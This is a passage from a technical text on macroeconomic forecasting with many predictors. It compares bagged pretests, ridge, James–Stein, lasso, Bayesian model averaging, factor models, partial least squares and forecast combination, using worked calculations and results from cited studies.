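In *Bagging or Combining (or Both)?* (2010), Rapach and Strauss forecast US employment growth with 30 predictors, selecting among them in each resample with individual t-tests. Lukas and Hillebrand report that these forecasts were very competitive with combinations of forecasts from simple models. Forecast combination is a more demanding comparison than a single pretest regression because it doesn't require dropping any of the 30 predictors.

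The same averaging can help with other all-or-nothing decisions. Lukas and Hillebrand cite Hillebrand and Medeiros (2010), who found that bagging the choice of lags improved forecasts of stock-market volatility. Another such decision is whether to set a coefficient to zero because its estimate has the wrong sign. The decision switches abruptly when the estimate crosses zero, although the coefficient used in the forecast does not jump. Gordon and Hall (2009) showed analytically that bagging can reduce the variance of the resulting estimate.

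Random forests apply bagging to regression trees, which split the observations into groups by the values of the predictors and forecast with the average of each group. The choice of where to split is unstable, much like the choice of which predictors to keep. *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* describes a version for time series that grows each tree on a block-bootstrap sample, with a random subset of the predictors, and averages the trees' forecasts. The theory of random forests covers only independent observations, so the main reason to use them with monthly economic data is how well they forecast.

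### Shrinking towards the break-even value

Lukas and Hillebrand also propose a kind of bagging that replaces the usual t-test with Clark and McCracken's test of equal forecast accuracy. If that test doesn't reject, they set the coefficient to the break-even value of one standard error instead of zero.

This requires knowing the sign of the coefficient. Economic theory might say, for example, that a rise in unemployment lowers inflation. If the predictor is defined so that the expected sign is positive, the critical value for a one-sided 5% test is 2.64, which is the usual 1.64 plus 1. Measured in standard errors, the bagged coefficient is approximately

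tΦ(t − c) + φ(t − c) + Φ(c − t)

The last term comes from the resamples in which the test fails to reject. It keeps the coefficient close to one standard error when the evidence is weak. The coefficient is about 1.01 standard errors for a t-statistic of 0, 1.10 for 1, 1.58 for 2 and 2.65 for 3. Even when the t-statistic is negative, the coefficient is about one standard error and has the sign that theory predicts.

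The coefficient equals 1 plus the ordinary one-sided bagged coefficient calculated at t − 1, so the method's mean squared error at strength τ equals that of ordinary one-sided bagging at τ − 1.

| Strength (τ) | One-sided pretest | Ordinary one-sided bagging | Bagging towards the break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
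| 4 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.29 |

The gain is large for strengths of 1 and 2. At zero, the method is worse than using the full least-squares coefficient, because it assumes an effect that doesn't exist. If the sign taken from theory is wrong and the true strength is −1, the error is about 4, compared with 1 for either keeping or dropping the predictor.

Lukas and Hillebrand checked this in 10,000 simulated samples for each case. With 200 observations, one-step-ahead forecasts, a moderately persistent predictor and 5% tests, the average errors beyond the unavoidable noise, multiplied by 100, were:

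| Strength (τ) | Predictor dropped | Predictor kept | Pretest | Ordinary bagging | Bagging towards the break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.78 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 2.26 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 4.87 | 1.83 | 2.76 | 2.03 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 18.29 | 2.74 | 2.84 | 2.90 | 3.05 |

These errors include the error from estimating the mean, which affects every method, so they are not directly comparable with those in the previous table. The ranking within each row is close to the calculated ranking. The plain pretest beats ordinary bagging at strengths of 0 and 4, and the new method is best at 1 and 2.

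The gains were much smaller in Lukas and Hillebrand's forecasts of actual US inflation, described in the first section. Bagging towards the break-even value had a lower MSFE than ordinary bagging in 31 of 32 heavily overlapping comparisons, which covered two predictors, two estimation windows, tests at the 1% and 5% levels, and four horizons from one month to a year. The new method did best with unemployment, a 24-month window, a one-year horizon and a 1% test, where its MSFE was 3.3% below that of the forecast without a predictor. The full-model forecast in the same case was 6.6% worse than the forecast without a predictor. The new method improved significantly on leaving the predictor out only at the one-year horizon.

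Ordinary bagging had a lower MSFE than the plain pretest in only 11 of the 32 comparisons, fewer than theory might suggest. In the calculation above, no single predictor strength puts bagging towards the break-even value first, the pretest second and ordinary bagging third. The very short windows and changes in the relation over time may both help explain the results. The differences were mostly small, often less than 2% of the MSFE. For a forecaster with one weak predictor, these results give little reason to replace a pretest with ordinary bagging.

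Lukas and Hillebrand leave the extension to many predictors for later work, and it is not straightforward. With 30 correlated indicators, the forecaster would need to know the sign of each coefficient when the other 29 are in the regression. Theory may imply that higher output raises inflation, but it rarely gives the sign of the effect of hours worked once production and new orders are held constant. Treating the coefficients one at a time also ignores the correlation between their estimation errors. Replacing the indicators with uncorrelated combinations of them would remove that correlation, but the sign of a combination's coefficient is even harder to get from theory.

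## Keeping every predictor with a smaller coefficient

Bagging produces a smaller coefficient by repeating an include-or-drop test hundreds of times. Other methods shrink the least-squares coefficients directly. The table shows the coefficient each method would use for three of the 30 indicators, whose t-statistics are 1, 2 and 3. All 30 are assumed to be uncorrelated, with squared t-statistics that average 2. Coefficients are measured in standard errors, so the least-squares coefficient equals the t-statistic.

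| Method | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pretest, c = 1.96 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Bagged pretest, c = 1.96 | 0.42 | 1.43 | 2.78 |
| Ridge regression, λ = T | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| James–Stein | 0.53 | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Bayesian model averaging, q = 0.5, g = 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 2.26 |
| Lasso, subtracting one standard error | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The settings λ, q and g, explained below, are only examples. The forecaster can make each method shrink more or less.

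### Ridge regression

Ridge regression picks the coefficients that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ(β₁² + β₂² + … + βₙ²)

The second term penalises large coefficients. When the predictors are uncorrelated and standardised, it multiplies every least-squares coefficient by T/(T + λ), whatever the predictor's t-statistic. With T = 120 observations, setting λ = 120 halves every coefficient.

Keeping a share s of a coefficient gives a mean squared error, in units of σ²/T, of

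s² + (1 − s)²τ²

The first term is variance and the second is squared bias. If the squared strengths of all the predictors average m, the best single share is m/(1 + m), and the average error per predictor is also m/(1 + m). This is less than 1, the error from keeping the whole coefficient, and less than m, the error from dropping it. So ridge with the right λ always beats both the full-model and the no-predictor forecast. But the wrong λ can make the forecast less accurate than the full model's. For example, halving the coefficients when every strength is 3 adds 0.63σ² to the MSFE, compared with 0.25σ² for the full model.

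When predictors are correlated, ridge applies the most shrinkage to the combinations that vary least in the sample. For industrial production and hours worked, with a correlation of 0.9, setting λ = T keeps 66% of the coefficient on their sum but only 9% of the coefficient on their difference. The two indicators therefore get similar coefficients, and a small change in the data moves both slightly. When all the predictors move together, ridge relies mainly on their common movements. According to *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025), work from 2008 showed that in this case ridge is equivalent to a factor model in large samples.

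### James–Stein

The James–Stein estimator also keeps one share of every coefficient, but it calculates the share from the data:

share kept = 1 − (n − 2)σ²/(sum of squared fitted values)

The fitted values are the full regression's predictions for the months in the sample. With uncorrelated predictors, the share equals 1 − (n − 2)/(nF), where F is the joint F-statistic. The estimator is thus a gradual version of the joint F-test. With 30 predictors, the 5% test switches from dropping everything to keeping everything at F = 1.59, where James–Stein keeps 41% of each coefficient. At F = 2 it keeps 53%. (The usual version sets the share to zero if the formula gives a negative number.)

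Estimating the share from the data adds little error. If S is the sum of the squared strengths, the total error of James–Stein is at most 2 + (n − 2)S/(n − 2 + S), in units of σ²/T. The best fixed share gives nS/(n + S), so estimating the share adds no more error than estimating two extra coefficients would. When all 30 strengths are 1, the best share is 0.5, and the estimated share typically falls between 0.40 and 0.62. Even at the ends of that range, the error per predictor is about 0.52 instead of 0.50.

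With few predictors, the error from estimating the share removes most of the gain from shrinking. For three predictors of strength 1, the total error is 3 with least squares, 2.6 with James–Stein and 1.5 with the best fixed share.

### Where James–Stein can lose to least squares

With three or more predictors, James–Stein has a lower expected in-sample error than least squares whatever the true coefficients. In-sample error measures how well the regression is estimated at the predictor values already in the sample, but a forecaster needs estimates at new values. Huber and Leeb (2012), in *Shrinkage estimators for prediction out-of-sample*, show that James–Stein can do much worse than least squares at new values. In their example with 160 independent predictors and 200 observations, its error beyond the unavoidable noise was up to 4.27 times that of least squares.

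This happens because, with so many predictors, some combination of them will by chance hardly vary in the sample. If all the predictive content lies in that combination, the fitted values vary little, so the formula gives a small share and James–Stein shrinks the coefficients heavily. In new data the combination varies as much as any other, so the forecast misses a large part of its effect.

Huber and Leeb prove that in large samples, James–Stein does worse than least squares for some set of coefficients whenever n/T is above 1/9. For 120 observations, that means 14 or more predictors. With 30 predictors, their large-sample formula gives a worst-case error 12.5% above that of least squares. But that would happen only if the predictors explained about 43% of the variance of inflation, entirely through the combination of them that happened to vary least.

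The typical case is much better. For any fixed set of coefficients, the chance that the sample makes James–Stein noticeably worse than least squares goes to zero as the sample grows. Under the same theory, when every strength is 1, James–Stein adds 0.15σ² to the MSFE and least squares adds 0.33σ². But the theory assumes that new predictor values come from the same distribution as those in the sample. Economic indicators that barely moved relative to one another for ten years can diverge sharply in a crisis, so the bad case is probably more likely in practice than the theorem implies.

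A forecaster can also use separate shares for separate groups of predictors. Leeb and Senitschnig (2018), in *Prediction out-of-sample using block shrinkage estimators*, study this for two groups. If the forecaster correctly puts five indicators of strength 3 in one group and 25 of strength 0.5 in the other, two James–Stein shares add at most about 0.10σ² to the MSFE, compared with 0.17σ² for a single share. This calculation holds only if the grouping comes from outside the sample.

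Leeb and Senitschnig also let the forecaster choose among many such models by their estimated out-of-sample error. They prove that, in large samples, the chosen model is nearly as good as the best one, without assuming that only a few predictors matter. The constants in their bounds are so large that the result guarantees nothing with 120 observations.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging starts from a prior in which each predictor belongs in the regression with probability q. In the version that Stock and Watson use, the strengths of the predictors that belong have a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/g, and the other strengths are zero. The forecast averages over all the possible regressions, weighted by their probability given the data. For uncorrelated predictors this gives the weight

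ψ(t) = q b φ(bt) / {(1 + g)[q b φ(bt) + (1 − q)φ(t)]}, with b = √(g/(1 + g))

The weight is the probability that the predictor belongs, given its t-statistic, multiplied by 1/(1 + g), the share that ridge would keep if the predictor certainly belonged. In the opening example, q is 0.5 and the strengths of the predictors that belong have a standard deviation of 2.

| t-statistic | Probability that the predictor belongs | Share of coefficient kept |
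|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 25% |
| 1 | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 69% | 55% |
| 3 | 94% | 75% |

Keeping only the predictors with a probability above 50% would be a pretest with a critical value of about 1.42, almost the same as AIC's. Averaging uses the same probabilities but doesn't switch abruptly between dropping a predictor and keeping it. It also shrinks the coefficients of strong predictors less than those of weak ones, which ridge can't do. If q is 1, every predictor certainly belongs and the method becomes ridge.

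### The lasso

The lasso replaces ridge's squared penalty with one on absolute values:

sum of squared errors + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₙ|)

With uncorrelated, standardised predictors, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, c = λ/(2σ√T) standard errors, and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero. So ψ(t) is 1 − c/|t| if |t| is greater than c, and zero otherwise.

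Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, recall that ridge gives the most probable coefficients under a normal prior, and the lasso gives them under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and fatter tails than the normal.

When predictors are uncorrelated, the lasso keeps exactly those that a pretest with the same c would keep. But a predictor that barely passes the threshold enters with a coefficient near zero, so a tiny change in the data can't make the forecast jump. The lasso also introduces bias because it shrinks even the largest coefficient estimates by c, and their mean squared error tends to 1 + c² as the true coefficient grows. Forecasters sometimes remove this bias by re-estimating the selected regression with least squares, but with uncorrelated predictors this turns the lasso back into a pretest.

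The next table adds James–Stein and the lasso to the comparison of 30 uncorrelated predictors. Each figure is again the amount added to the unavoidable noise, calculated with the noise variance treated as known. The full model adds 0.25σ² in every row.

| Strengths of the 30 predictors | Pretest, c = 1.96 | Bagged pretest | James–Stein | Lasso, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.07σ² | 0.09σ² | 0.02σ² | 0.04σ² |
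| One of 3, the rest 0 | 0.08σ² | 0.10σ² | 0.07σ² | 0.05σ² |
| One of 10, the rest 0 | 0.08σ² | 0.10σ² | 0.20σ² | 0.05σ² |
| Five of 3, the rest 0.5 | 0.20σ² | 0.16σ² | 0.17σ² | 0.15σ² |
| Ten of 2, the rest 0 | 0.25σ² | 0.18σ² | 0.15σ² | 0.16σ² |
| All 1 | 0.31σ² | 0.19σ² | 0.14σ² | 0.18σ² |
| All 2 | 0.61σ² | 0.34σ² | 0.21σ² | 0.40σ² |
| All 3 | 0.49σ² | 0.38σ² | 0.23σ² | 0.49σ² |

James–Stein never does worse than the full model here, and it is clearly the best method when the predictors are equally strong. It does badly when one predictor is very strong and the rest are useless, because it scales all coefficients by the same share, so reducing the noise also shrinks the good predictor's coefficient. That is the only row in which the pretest beats it. The lasso does well whenever most predictors are useless, but c = 1 is too high when all of them are useful.

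Correlation between indicators makes the lasso's selections unstable. Suppose again that production and hours have a correlation of 0.9 and equal coefficients, each of which would have a strength of 2 if the indicators were uncorrelated. With c = 1, the lasso keeps both in about 48% of samples, only production in 26% and only hours in 26%. Two independent samples therefore give different selections nearly two-thirds of the time. The forecast is much more stable than the selection, because an indicator's coefficient shrinks gradually to zero before the indicator drops out.

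### Choosing how much to shrink

A forecaster who fixes λ, or q and g, in advance adds no estimation error but may shrink by the wrong amount. Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the data instead. The 30 t-statistics are draws from one distribution, which combines the spread of the true strengths with sampling error. Stock and Watson show that the Bayesian weight depends only on this distribution:

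ψ(t) = 1 + ℓ(t)/t

where ℓ(t) is the slope of the logarithm of its density at t. If the t-statistics are normal with mean zero and variance 2, the slope is −t/2 and the weight is one half for every predictor. Estimating that variance from the average squared t-statistic gives almost exactly James–Stein. The forecaster can instead estimate both q and g, so that the weight rises with t. But 30 t-statistics contain limited information about whether a few predictors are strong or many are weak.

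Cross-validation is the usual way to choose the penalty λ for ridge and the lasso. In Breiman's simulations, choosing ridge's λ this way added about a third as much error as choosing the size of a subset.

The lasso penalty can also be set by a theoretical rule designed to keep out irrelevant predictors. The version in *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) gives a penalty of c = 3.46 for 30 uncorrelated predictors, which would drop all three predictors in the opening example. This is far too strict for forecasting with many weak predictors. Cross-validation can instead choose a very weak penalty. *Scalable estimation of VARMA models* (2026) applies lasso-type models to data with a strong daily cycle, and cross-validation chose the weakest available penalty in every window. The sparse models still forecast worse than every dense one, though the paper limits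 this conclusion to its own data.

The best number of lags to include also depends on the amount of shrinkage. González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2025), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, study this for vector autoregressions, which forecast several series from the past values of all of them. In one of their examples without misspecification, one lag beats two if the forecaster doesn't shrink the coefficients, but two lags with a little shrinkage beat one lag without any. A forecaster who first tests the second lag and drops it would miss the better forecast.

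González-Casasús and Schorfheide propose jointly choosing the shrinkage, the number of lags, and whether to forecast several periods ahead directly or by repeating a one-period forecast. Their criterion estimates the forecast error of each combination, allowing for a slightly misspecified model. The estimate is right on average but stays noisy however long the sample is. Because they assume that the misspecification shrinks as the sample grows, like the local-to-zero coefficients in the first section, the chosen λ never converges to the ideal value. James–Stein avoids most of this problem by pooling information across many coefficients.

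Researchers more often choose λ and the lag length by the marginal likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under each prior. In simulations with a correct model, the marginal likelihood gave somewhat lower forecast errors than the new criterion. With a misspecified model, the results were mixed, although González-Casasús and Schorfheide conclude that the new criterion works much better. With 250 observations, the new criterion had the lower error in 13 of 24 misspecified cases, sometimes by a wide margin, but the higher error in all six cases with 20 variables and forecasts two periods ahead.

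### Do a few predictors carry the content?

The best method depends on how predictive content is spread among the candidates. According to Giannone and colleagues, Abadie and Kasy (2019) found that pretesting works well when some coefficients are zero and the others are clearly separated from zero. Ridge works best when the effects are smoothly distributed, with no gap between useless and useful predictors.

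Giannone and colleagues tried to learn from the data which case is more common in economics. Their prior resembles the one for Bayesian model averaging above. Each coefficient is zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise comes from a normal distribution. They treated q and the variance of that distribution as unknown, and started with every value of q equally likely. They applied the model to six well-known datasets.

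| Target | Candidates | Observations | Share of candidates that the data favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 23% |
| Economic growth across countries | 60 | 90 | All |
| Return on US stocks over Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | All, but with very weak evidence |
| Returns on individual US stocks | 144 | 1.4 million | Intermediate |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very few |
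| US court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | All or nearly all |

Only the murder-rate data favoured a clearly sparse model. Squared income entered it 65% of the time, and the next most frequent predictor about 10%. For industrial production, the favoured share of 23% amounts to about 30 predictors, but which 30 was unclear from the data, and no candidate was systematically excluded. T-tests on such data will still give a forecaster a definite list, but many other lists would fit about as well.

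The results also showed that the more predictors a model included, the smaller its coefficients had to be. A pretest cannot shrink coefficients, so it can limit estimation error only by dropping predictors, and it will pick a short list even when many predictors matter. Giannone and colleagues show something similar for the lasso with the theoretical penalty. In their simulation of 200 observations and 100 predictors, all of them relevant, the lasso set most of the coefficients to zero. With 100 uncorrelated predictors, that penalty corresponds to c = 3.8, whereas the predictors' typical strength would be only about 1.4 even if they explained half of the target's variance.

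Fava and Lopes object that the normal prior itself favours dense models. They added two columns of random numbers to five of the datasets and re-estimated the model. The random predictors entered the model 2% and 4% of the time in the murder-rate data, 12% and 21% in the industrial-production data, and 71% and 48% in the data on the overall stock return. They drew only one pair of random predictors for each dataset, so the exact figures mean little, but when a random predictor enters 71% of the time, it is hard to treat these frequencies as evidence that a predictor matters.

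Their explanation is that including a predictor with a tiny coefficient is almost the same as leaving it out, so the two fit the data almost equally well. The formula for Bayesian model averaging shows the effect. With q = 0.5 and a t-statistic of exactly zero, the probability that a predictor belongs is 9% if the strengths of relevant predictors have a standard deviation of 10, 31% if it is 2, and 47% if it is 0.5. In the last case, the method would shrink a very small coefficient to about 9% of its size, so the 47% probability has almost no effect on the forecast.

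Fava and Lopes then replaced the normal distribution with one that has fatter tails. Only 7 of the 130 candidates in the industrial-production data then entered the model more than half the time, and the number in the court data fell from 106 of 138 to 30. They say that these results don't contradict the original conclusion, but that the method isn't robust enough to establish it.

The objection weakens the claim that economic data are dense more than it weakens the claim that the relevant predictors are hard to identify. If changing the shape of the prior changes the number of predictors from 106 to 30, the data contain little information about which ones belong. A t-test has the same problem, because the forecaster has to choose its critical value, which plays much the same role as the prior.

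More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* says sparse methods see limited use in macroeconomics because the predictors move together so strongly. In asset pricing, *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) finds that dense models do better when the list of candidates is short, but that sparse models catch up as it grows. With the longest list, the sparse portfolio's Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by volatility) was 3.59, only slightly higher than the dense portfolio's 3.53.

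### Rewriting the predictors

Whether a regression is sparse also depends on how the forecaster writes the predictors. Suppose the candidates include the three-month Treasury rate, r₁, and the federal funds rate, r₂. The forecaster could replace the first with the gap between them, since

a r₁ + b r₂ = a(r₁ − r₂) + (a + b)r₂

The full-model forecast is the same in both versions, and the t-statistic on the gap equals the t-statistic on r₁ in the original regression. But the other t-test changes from a test of b = 0 to a test of a + b = 0. If only the gap matters, the first version needs two predictors and the second needs one. Pretest, lasso and ridge forecasts can therefore change with the version. The James–Stein forecast doesn't change, because it multiplies the full-model forecast by a fraction that depends only on the fitted values.

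Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, measure how much such choices matter in three published studies that estimate causal effects and use sparse methods to choose control variables. One study estimates how far the deaths of white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South, and selects controls with t-tests at a critical value of 2.575. The regression has 4,903 observations and 2,252 controls. Many of the controls are indicators for states and years, so the researcher must leave out one state and one year as the baseline. Changing the baseline doesn't affect least squares, but it moved the estimate after selection from 0.24 to 0.66, with a standard error of about 0.15. The least-squares estimate with all the controls was 0.12.

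A t-test on a state's indicator tests whether that state differs from the baseline state, so changing the baseline changes all of these hypotheses. Indicators for months or quarters in a forecasting regression have the same problem.

Kolesár and colleagues also show that sparse forms are rare. Suppose only one of 50 controls matters, and a researcher replaces all 50 with random uncorrelated combinations of them. By their approximation, the chance that the new version is even approximately sparse is below 1 in 10²¹. Researchers don't rewrite their data at random, and economic reasoning may favour one version, such as the gap between two interest rates. A forecaster who relies on selection needs a reason like this to expect a sparse form.

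Kolesár and colleagues recommend ordinary least squares for estimating one effect, unless the number of controls is close to or above the number of observations. With 30 controls and 120 observations, a sparse method could reduce the variance of that estimate by at most a quarter. This advice doesn't apply to forecasting, because a forecast adds up the errors in all 30 coefficients. When every strength is 1, James–Stein reduces that combined error by more than half without selecting any predictors.

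## Summarising the predictors or combining small models

James–Stein needs estimates from the full regression, so a forecaster with 200 indicators and 120 months of data can't use it. Ridge and the lasso still work in that case. So do factor forecasts, which regress the target on a few weighted sums of the predictors, and forecast combination, which averages the forecasts from many small regressions.

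### Factor forecasts

To make a factor forecast of inflation from the 30 indicators, the forecaster takes these steps:

1. Standardise each indicator to a mean of zero and a variance of one.
2. Find the weighted sum of the indicators with the largest variance, among all sums whose squared weights add up to one. This is the first principal component.
3. Find the sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first component, and continue until there are, say, three components.
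4. Regress next month's inflation on the three components, usually together with inflation's own past.
5. Put this month's values of the components into that regression.

The regression has three coefficients for the indicators instead of 30, so estimating them adds about 0.025σ² to the MSFE instead of 0.25σ². It would still have three with 200 indicators. The component weights also contain estimation error, but they are estimated from the indicators alone, so they can't fit the noise in inflation.

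The method assumes that a few common factors drive most of the predictors:

xᵢ(t) = λᵢF(t) + eᵢ(t)

Here F(t) is the factor, λᵢ is its effect on predictor i, and eᵢ(t) is the part specific to that predictor. Averaging many predictors cancels most of the specific parts. If the factor accounts for 10% of each predictor's variance, it accounts for 77% of the variance of an average of 30 predictors and 94% of an average of 130. Extra predictors therefore improve the estimate of the factor, whereas in a full regression they add estimation error. Stock and Watson (2006), in *Forecasting and Now-Casting with Disparate Predictors*, call this benefit of extra predictors a "blessing" of dimensionality.

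Stock and Watson estimated nine factors from 132 monthly US series. The first tracks real activity and accounts for 93% of the variation in industrial production. The second and third track prices and account for 66% of the variation in consumer price inflation. The seventh accounts for 28% of the variation in the trade-weighted exchange rate and little else.

The forecaster still has to decide how many components to use. If the criterion uses only the predictors, like the one used to choose the nine factors, the target does not affect the number chosen. Keeping the components with significant t-statistics is pretesting again, applied to components instead of indicators.

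### When a small component matters

Principal components analysis orders weighted sums of the predictors by their variance, and the sum that varies most may not forecast best. If two interest rates have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, their sum accounts for 95% of their total variance and the gap between them for 5%. If inflation depends only on the gap, the first component, which is the sum, is useless for forecasting it because the sum and the gap are uncorrelated.

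There is still some reason to favour the large components. A component's strength is proportional to its coefficient times its standard deviation, so the gap would need a coefficient about 4.4 times that of the sum to be equally strong. It therefore makes sense to drop the small components if nothing suggests that they have larger coefficients. But whether they do depends on the target, and can't be checked from the predictors alone. *Targeted empirical Bayes for more supervised joint factor analysis* (2025) cites a dataset from Hadi and Ling (1998) in which only the last component is related to the outcome, although the others together explain 99.96% of the predictors' variation.

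Economic examples are less extreme. Hounyo and Li (2026), in *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak*, give the example of the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. It affects only a few interest-rate and credit series, so it explains little of the variance of a large dataset, but it is among the most reliable predictors of output growth and recessions.

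A factor that affects few series is also hard to estimate, and extra predictors help only if the factor affects enough of them. Suppose a factor accounts for half the variance of each of five series, and the sample has 120 months. The first principal component of those five series has a squared correlation of about 0.83 with the factor. If the forecaster adds 125 unrelated series, the squared correlation falls to 0.61, according to a standard large-sample approximation. With more than about 480 series in total, it falls to zero, because chance correlations among the unrelated series produce components that vary more than the real one.

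### Screening the predictors first

One remedy is to extract the factors only from predictors that appear to help forecast the target. Bai and Ng (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors*, regress the target on its own past values and one predictor at a time, keep the predictors whose t-statistics exceed a critical value, and extract principal components from those. In another version, they rank the predictors with the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, and extract components from the top 30. Unlike the separate t-tests, this ranking takes the other predictors into account.

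They tested both versions on US inflation from 1970 to 2003, using 132 monthly series. The table gives the MSFE relative to that of a forecast based on past inflation alone.

| Months ahead | Factors from all 132 series | After a t-test screen, c = 1.65 | From the 30 top-ranked series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 24 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

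The t-test screen improved on unscreened factors one month ahead but did worse at one and two years, including with critical values of 1.28 and 2.58. The ranking helped at every horizon, though by only one to three percentage points. Bai and Ng conclude that targeting improves factor forecasts, but their results support this much better for the ranking than for the t-test.

Screening brings back the unstable decisions. Bai and Ng repeated the selection each month as the sample grew. For forecasts one month ahead, the t-test was inconsistent on about 45% of the 132 series, selecting each of them in 20% to 80% of the samples. For forecasts a year ahead, the figure was 27%. Successive samples differed by only one month, so selections from independent samples would probably have disagreed more.

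The forecast usually changes much less than the list of selected predictors does. Suppose 60 series pass the screen and a common factor accounts for half the variance of each. Dropping one series changes their average, which is close to the first principal component, by about a sixtieth of its standard deviation. If a strict test leaves only five series, dropping one changes the average by about a fifth of its standard deviation. The forecast can still change sharply when a factor affects only a few closely related series. Their t-statistics rise and fall together, so the whole group may pass in one sample and fail in the next, which removes the factor from the forecast.

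A single screen can also miss a factor that helps predict the target only in combination with others. In *Prediction When Factors are Weak*, Giglio, Xiu and Zhang therefore repeat the screen. They select the predictors most correlated with the target, extract one factor, and remove its effect from the target and from all the predictors, selected or not. They then screen the remainders for the next factor. They prove that the forecast is consistent even when ordinary principal components miss the weak factors, provided that a large enough group of predictors depends on all the factors.

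Scaled principal components avoid the cut-off. This method, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2022, multiplies each standardised predictor by its slope in a regression of the target on that predictor alone, so a predictor with a small slope has little influence on the components. Hounyo and Li scale the predictors and then apply the repeated screen. Using more than 1,500 monthly predictors, they report more accurate forecasts of eight quarterly US series than other factor methods produce. The selected predictors changed markedly during the COVID-19 crisis.

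Using the target to extract factors can improve forecasts only slightly, even when the factors are weak. In the simulations in *Supervised Dynamic PCA* (2023), the factors affected only 10 to 40 of 300 or 500 predictors. A method that used the target gave only slightly better forecasts than ordinary principal components when both included lagged values. Two other methods without lags did clearly worse, so including lags mattered more here than how the factors were extracted.

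### Partial least squares and the three-pass filter

Partial least squares builds the target into the factor itself. For standardised predictors, it weights each one by its slope in a single-predictor regression and adds them up:

z(t) = b₁x₁(t) + b₂x₂(t) + … + bₙxₙ(t)

The forecaster then regresses the target on z. To get a second factor, they remove the effect of z from both the predictors and the target, then repeat the calculation.

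Kelly and Pruitt's three-pass regression filter estimates a similar factor with ordinary regressions. In its simplest form, the first pass regresses each predictor on the target over time, which gives one slope per predictor. The second pass runs a separate regression for each month, of that month's predictor values on those slopes, which gives the month's factor. The third pass regresses the target on the factor. With standardised predictors and no constants in the first two passes, the factor is proportional to z. The first pass can also use other series in place of the target, for instance if economic theory suggests what drives the target.

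Neither method makes an include-or-drop decision, but both can overfit badly. If the predictors are uncorrelated in the sample, the slopes b₁ to bₙ are the full model's coefficients, and z is the full-model forecast. Thirty irrelevant predictors would then add 0.25σ² to the MSFE, as they do in the full model. The last regression would have an R² of about 0.25, and z would have a t-statistic of about 6.3, because z enters as a single predictor even though the forecaster estimated 30 coefficients to build it.

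Partial least squares therefore depends on correlation among the predictors. When one factor drives them all, their slopes are similar, z is close to their average, and the forecast is close to a factor forecast. Giglio and colleagues show, however, that partial least squares has the same bias as principal components when the factors are weak.

Ahn and Bae (2022), in *Forecasting with Partial Least Squares*, find that the best number of partial least squares factors can be much smaller than the number of common factors that affect the target. Adding more improves the in-sample fit but often makes forecasts worse. In their simulations and an application to real data, the first factor provided most of the predictive power, and using it alone often gave the best forecasts. Cross-validation didn't always find the best number.

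### Averaging one-predictor forecasts

Forecast combination leaves the predictors as they are. The forecaster regresses inflation on each of the 30 indicators separately, makes 30 forecasts, and averages them:

combined forecast = (1/n)[b₁x₁(T) + b₂x₂(T) + … + bₙxₙ(T)]

With uncorrelated predictors, the slope in each one-predictor model equals that predictor's coefficient in the full model, so averaging the n forecasts keeps 1/n of each coefficient. With 30 indicators that is 3%, so the combined forecast is almost the same as the no-predictor forecast. If every predictor has a strength of 1, combining adds 0.23σ² to the MSFE, compared with 0.25σ² for dropping all the predictors and 0.13σ² for halving the coefficients.

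Correlation makes the shrinkage much milder. When an indicator is alone in a regression, its slope includes part of the effect of every indicator correlated with it. Suppose every pair has a correlation of ρ and all the true coefficients are equal. The average then keeps a share

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

of the full effect. With 30 indicators and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 52%. The combined forecast in this example is proportional to the sum of the indicators, which is also the first principal component. Equal weighting is then much the same as a one-factor forecast with its coefficient halved.

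### Why estimated weights often do worse

Weights based on past performance often do no better than equal weights, even though equal weights ignore differences in accuracy between the forecasts. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. A calculation with two forecasts shows why it happens.

Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are 0.72 and 0.28, which give a combined error variance of 0.966. Equal weights give 0.988, so knowing the best weights would reduce the error variance by only about 2%. Estimating the weight by least squares from P past forecasts adds about 0.966/P to the MSFE, as with any other estimated coefficient. Estimated weights therefore give a lower MSFE than equal weights only with more than about 43 past forecasts.

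With 30 forecasts there are 29 free weights. Estimating them from 60 past forecasts raises the error variance of the best combination by 48% under the first-order formula, and nearly doubles it under the exact formula from the first section. Equal weights avoid this increase. They are also the best weights under some conditions, one of which is that the forecasts are equally accurate. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) argues that equal accuracy is a plausible default when the forecaster is unsure which forecast is best.

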